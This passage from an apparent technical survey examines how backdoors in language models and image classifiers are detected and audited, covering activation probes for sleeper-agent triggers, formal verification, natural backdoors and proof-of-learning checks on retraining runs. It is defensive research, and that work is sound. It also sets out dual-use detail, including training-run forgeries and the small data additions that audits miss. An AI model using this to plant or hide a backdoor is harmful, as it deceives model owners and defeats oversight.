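Without such a reference, a detector's usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. If ten of 10,000 models had this backdoor, Zeng and colleagues' detector, which has a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, would correctly flag about nine models and wrongly flag about 969. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. A warning is more likely to be correct for an owner who already has a specific reason to suspect a model than for a hub that scans every model.

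The activations can show changes too. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A crosscoder takes the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side. A differential autoencoder takes only the difference Δa between them and learns features f and a reconstruction Δâ that minimise

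‖Δa − Δâ‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.

The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Of 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger. Kumar treated a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 prompts. For the best differential feature, all 125 contained the trigger. Its precision was therefore 100%, its recall 125/500 = 25%, and its false-alarm rate zero. Kumar's overall score combines these as

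2 · (1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) · (1 − 0) = 0.40.

The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or less in the main comparison, so the difference between the two designs is large. But no feature could have scored more than 0.40, because a feature active on 125 prompts cannot cover 500 triggers. Kumar also chose the best feature, out of at least 3,840, by checking which prompts contained the trigger. An owner who does not know the trigger would have to work out which feature to examine.

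Individual neurons may be easier to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This supports looking inside a repaired model even when its answers seem harmless.

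### Probes detect triggers but may not control them

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The usual version uses a direction v, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. The suspicion score for a new prompt with activation h is v·h.

In a test by the TrojAI organisers, probes trained on prompts with and without the real trigger had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. A probe's performance therefore depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Anthropic similarly warns that the clear signal from its own probes on the models of Hubinger and colleagues may come partly from the way the researchers inserted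 the backdoors.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether such a direction could also switch a backdoor off. They pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that such pushes do to a model's written answers.

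The probe may still work as a detector despite this result, because a feature can indicate that a trigger is present without causing the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some autoencoder features in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but had no control over the behaviour.

A probe of this kind also needs a trigger to react to, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for approving it beforehand. The same applies to methods that examine the model's answers. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of 92.5%, but they measured it on only 40 responses from a single model, half of them to prompts with the known trigger. The figure does not show how often the method would recognise a backdoored model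 whose trigger had not appeared.

### Proofs for small networks

Formal verification can cover every pattern within a defined set, including patterns nobody has thought of. Take a tiny classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, is the brightness of a road sign, and the second, x₂, is the brightness of a spot where an attacker could put a sticker. Its neurons and score are

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5), score = h₁ − 2h₂,

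and it answers "stop" if the score is above zero. For a sign with x₁ = 0.9, can any sticker change the answer?

The quickest method calculates a range for each neuron. For any sticker, h₁ is between 0.9 and 1.9, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.1, which is too low to prove anything. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines the value of h₁ for the darkest sticker with the value of h₂ for the brightest, and no sticker can be both.

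Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.9. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at least 1.4 and the score is at least 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The two cases prove that no sticker on this spot can change the answer for this sign.

In formal verification, each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Verification programs avoid splitting the problem for many of these neurons, but a language model with 8 billion parameters is still about 800 times as large as the biggest networks they can handle.

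The proof also covers only one image and one sticker position. A 4×4 sticker fits in 841 positions on a 32×32 image, and each new image needs its own proofs. A failed proof may mean that a sticker can change the model's answer, but that would not show that an attacker planted a backdoor.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models that nobody has attacked can have trigger-like weaknesses, often called natural backdoors. Some come from coincidences in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their sports fields. Somebody might then get a military base classified as a school by building a football pitch on it.

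Language models also respond to many harmless instructions that behave like triggers. Hughes and colleagues point out that "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output, much as a planted phrase does. A scanner that flagged every such phrase would therefore flag every useful model, including those with no backdoor.

The TrojAI organisers designed stickers to fool road-sign classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. Large stickers in the background fooled both kinds. Small stickers covering 5–15% of the sign were more like the planted triggers, and some of those designed for backdoored networks reproduced one. None of the other small stickers worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Small stickers with random noise hardly ever worked, which shows that the pattern mattered.

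Many clean networks would fail a test that required the search to find no trigger, so the repaired model only has to do no worse than a clean reference model. The tester has to run the same search on both models, with the same types of trigger and the same amount of computation, because a longer search tends to find stronger triggers.

An owner needs more than one reference model to know what is normal. Suppose the owner trains 19 clean networks with different random seeds and finds the strongest trigger for each. If the repaired network were no different from these, its strongest trigger would beat all 19 only one time in 20, so that result would be evidence of a problem at the usual 5% level. Training this many networks is practical for small image classifiers. For a large language model, the owner may have to use other public models as references, and these differ in many ways besides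 the backdoor.

The reference models should also have been trained similarly to the repaired network. In some TrojAI rounds, the clean models that detectors most often mistook for backdoored ones had received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs. Repairs such as I-BAU and SAU also use adversarial training, so the repair itself could make a network look suspicious.

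Comparing a model with clean models can give reason to suspect a backdoor even when a search does not find the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were much easier to manipulate with ordinary tricks than clean ones, although they attribute this partly to crude methods of planting the backdoor. For image classifiers, retuning on a few poisoned examples is another test for residual backdoors. None of these tests can rule out a cryptographically undetectable backdoor.

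### Auditing a retraining run

When a contractor retrains a model, the owner needs evidence that the contractor used the agreed data. The owner can start with proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests using it to check that a developer trained only on data from a public trust. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the examples used in between. The auditor checks that the first weights look random, then repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. A forged record could still pass these checks.

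Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made forgery harder by taking away the trainer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both come from a random seed that depends on the dataset:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r ).

H is a cryptographic hash, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes together, and r is a short number that the trainer chooses. Changing a single character in the data changes the seed, the starting weights and the entire order of the examples. The trainer therefore cannot first choose a convenient order and then find data that produces it. This rules out the reordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues and specially chosen starting weights.

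The auditor then tests whether each saved set of weights, called a checkpoint, really came from the declared data. A model is temporarily better at predicting the examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

M should rise sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the data d, then fall at later checkpoints. The new tests need only 1% of the examples and use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run.

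If something looks suspicious, the auditor replays that segment of the run. Calculations on large computing hardware vary slightly, so the new weights Ŵᵢ will not match the reported weights Wᵢ exactly. The auditor accepts the segment if the difference is small compared with how far the weights moved:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ · (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)] < ε.

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of forgery, mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

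| Forgery | What the trainer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier data after it |
| Interpolation | Hides the jump by inserting averaged weights | The inserted checkpoints show no jump in M for their declared data |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | Unusually large changes in the weights, and a replay that does not match |
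| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many declared examples with no jump in M |

Adding undisclosed training data is the forgery that matters most for backdoors and the hardest to catch. The tests based on M cannot detect it, because the auditor can only test examples they know about. Replay can reveal it, but only in the segments the auditor chooses. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying three would take a sixth of the original training compute. Three segments chosen at random would have a 90% chance of including an altered one if the trainer had added data to half of the segments, but only a 17% chance if the trainer had added data to one.

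The method of Choi and colleagues may miss small additions to the training data, even when it is applied to the segment that contains them. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It can also miss small changes to the weights, which an attacker could make without any data.

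To use the method, an auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, because the seed requires the data in advance and the model generates much of its own data during reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for language-model assistants, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning later in training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists verifying training data as unsolved, partly for this reason.

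Auditors normally have to see the trainer's data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to run the checks without showing the auditor these files. The trainer gives the auditor only hashes of them, and both agree on a neutral computing cluster that they trust. The cluster receives the actual files, runs the auditor's checks and reports the result.

### Cryptographic proofs and poisoned records

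A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster. It lets the trainer prove to an auditor that certain weights resulted from training on a certain dataset, without revealing either. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the training steps produce those weights from that data. ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also lets an auditor later request further calculations on the hidden data and receive a proof that the results are correct.

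The obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the trainer has to prove the arithmetic of every training step as well as carry it out. Choi and colleagues rejected cryptographic methods in 2023 as impractically slow for large models. According to the survey, more recent work has produced prototypes and measured which parts of training take the most computation to prove, but verifiable claims about how a model was made remain a longer-term goal.

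Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the trainer followed the declared procedure. If the declared data is poisoned or the declared code is malicious, following that procedure will plant the backdoor, and an auditor who replays the run will get matching weights. The auditor therefore also has to check the data's source and contents, and either inspect the code or use a trusted version of it.

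If an investigator identifies a poisoned document years after training, the model's owner can look up the document's hash in the committed dataset. A match shows that the model was trained on the document, and the owner can use the seed to find which training segment included it. The owner can then retrain from the last checkpoint before that segment, as with SISA, provided that no earlier segment contained poison.
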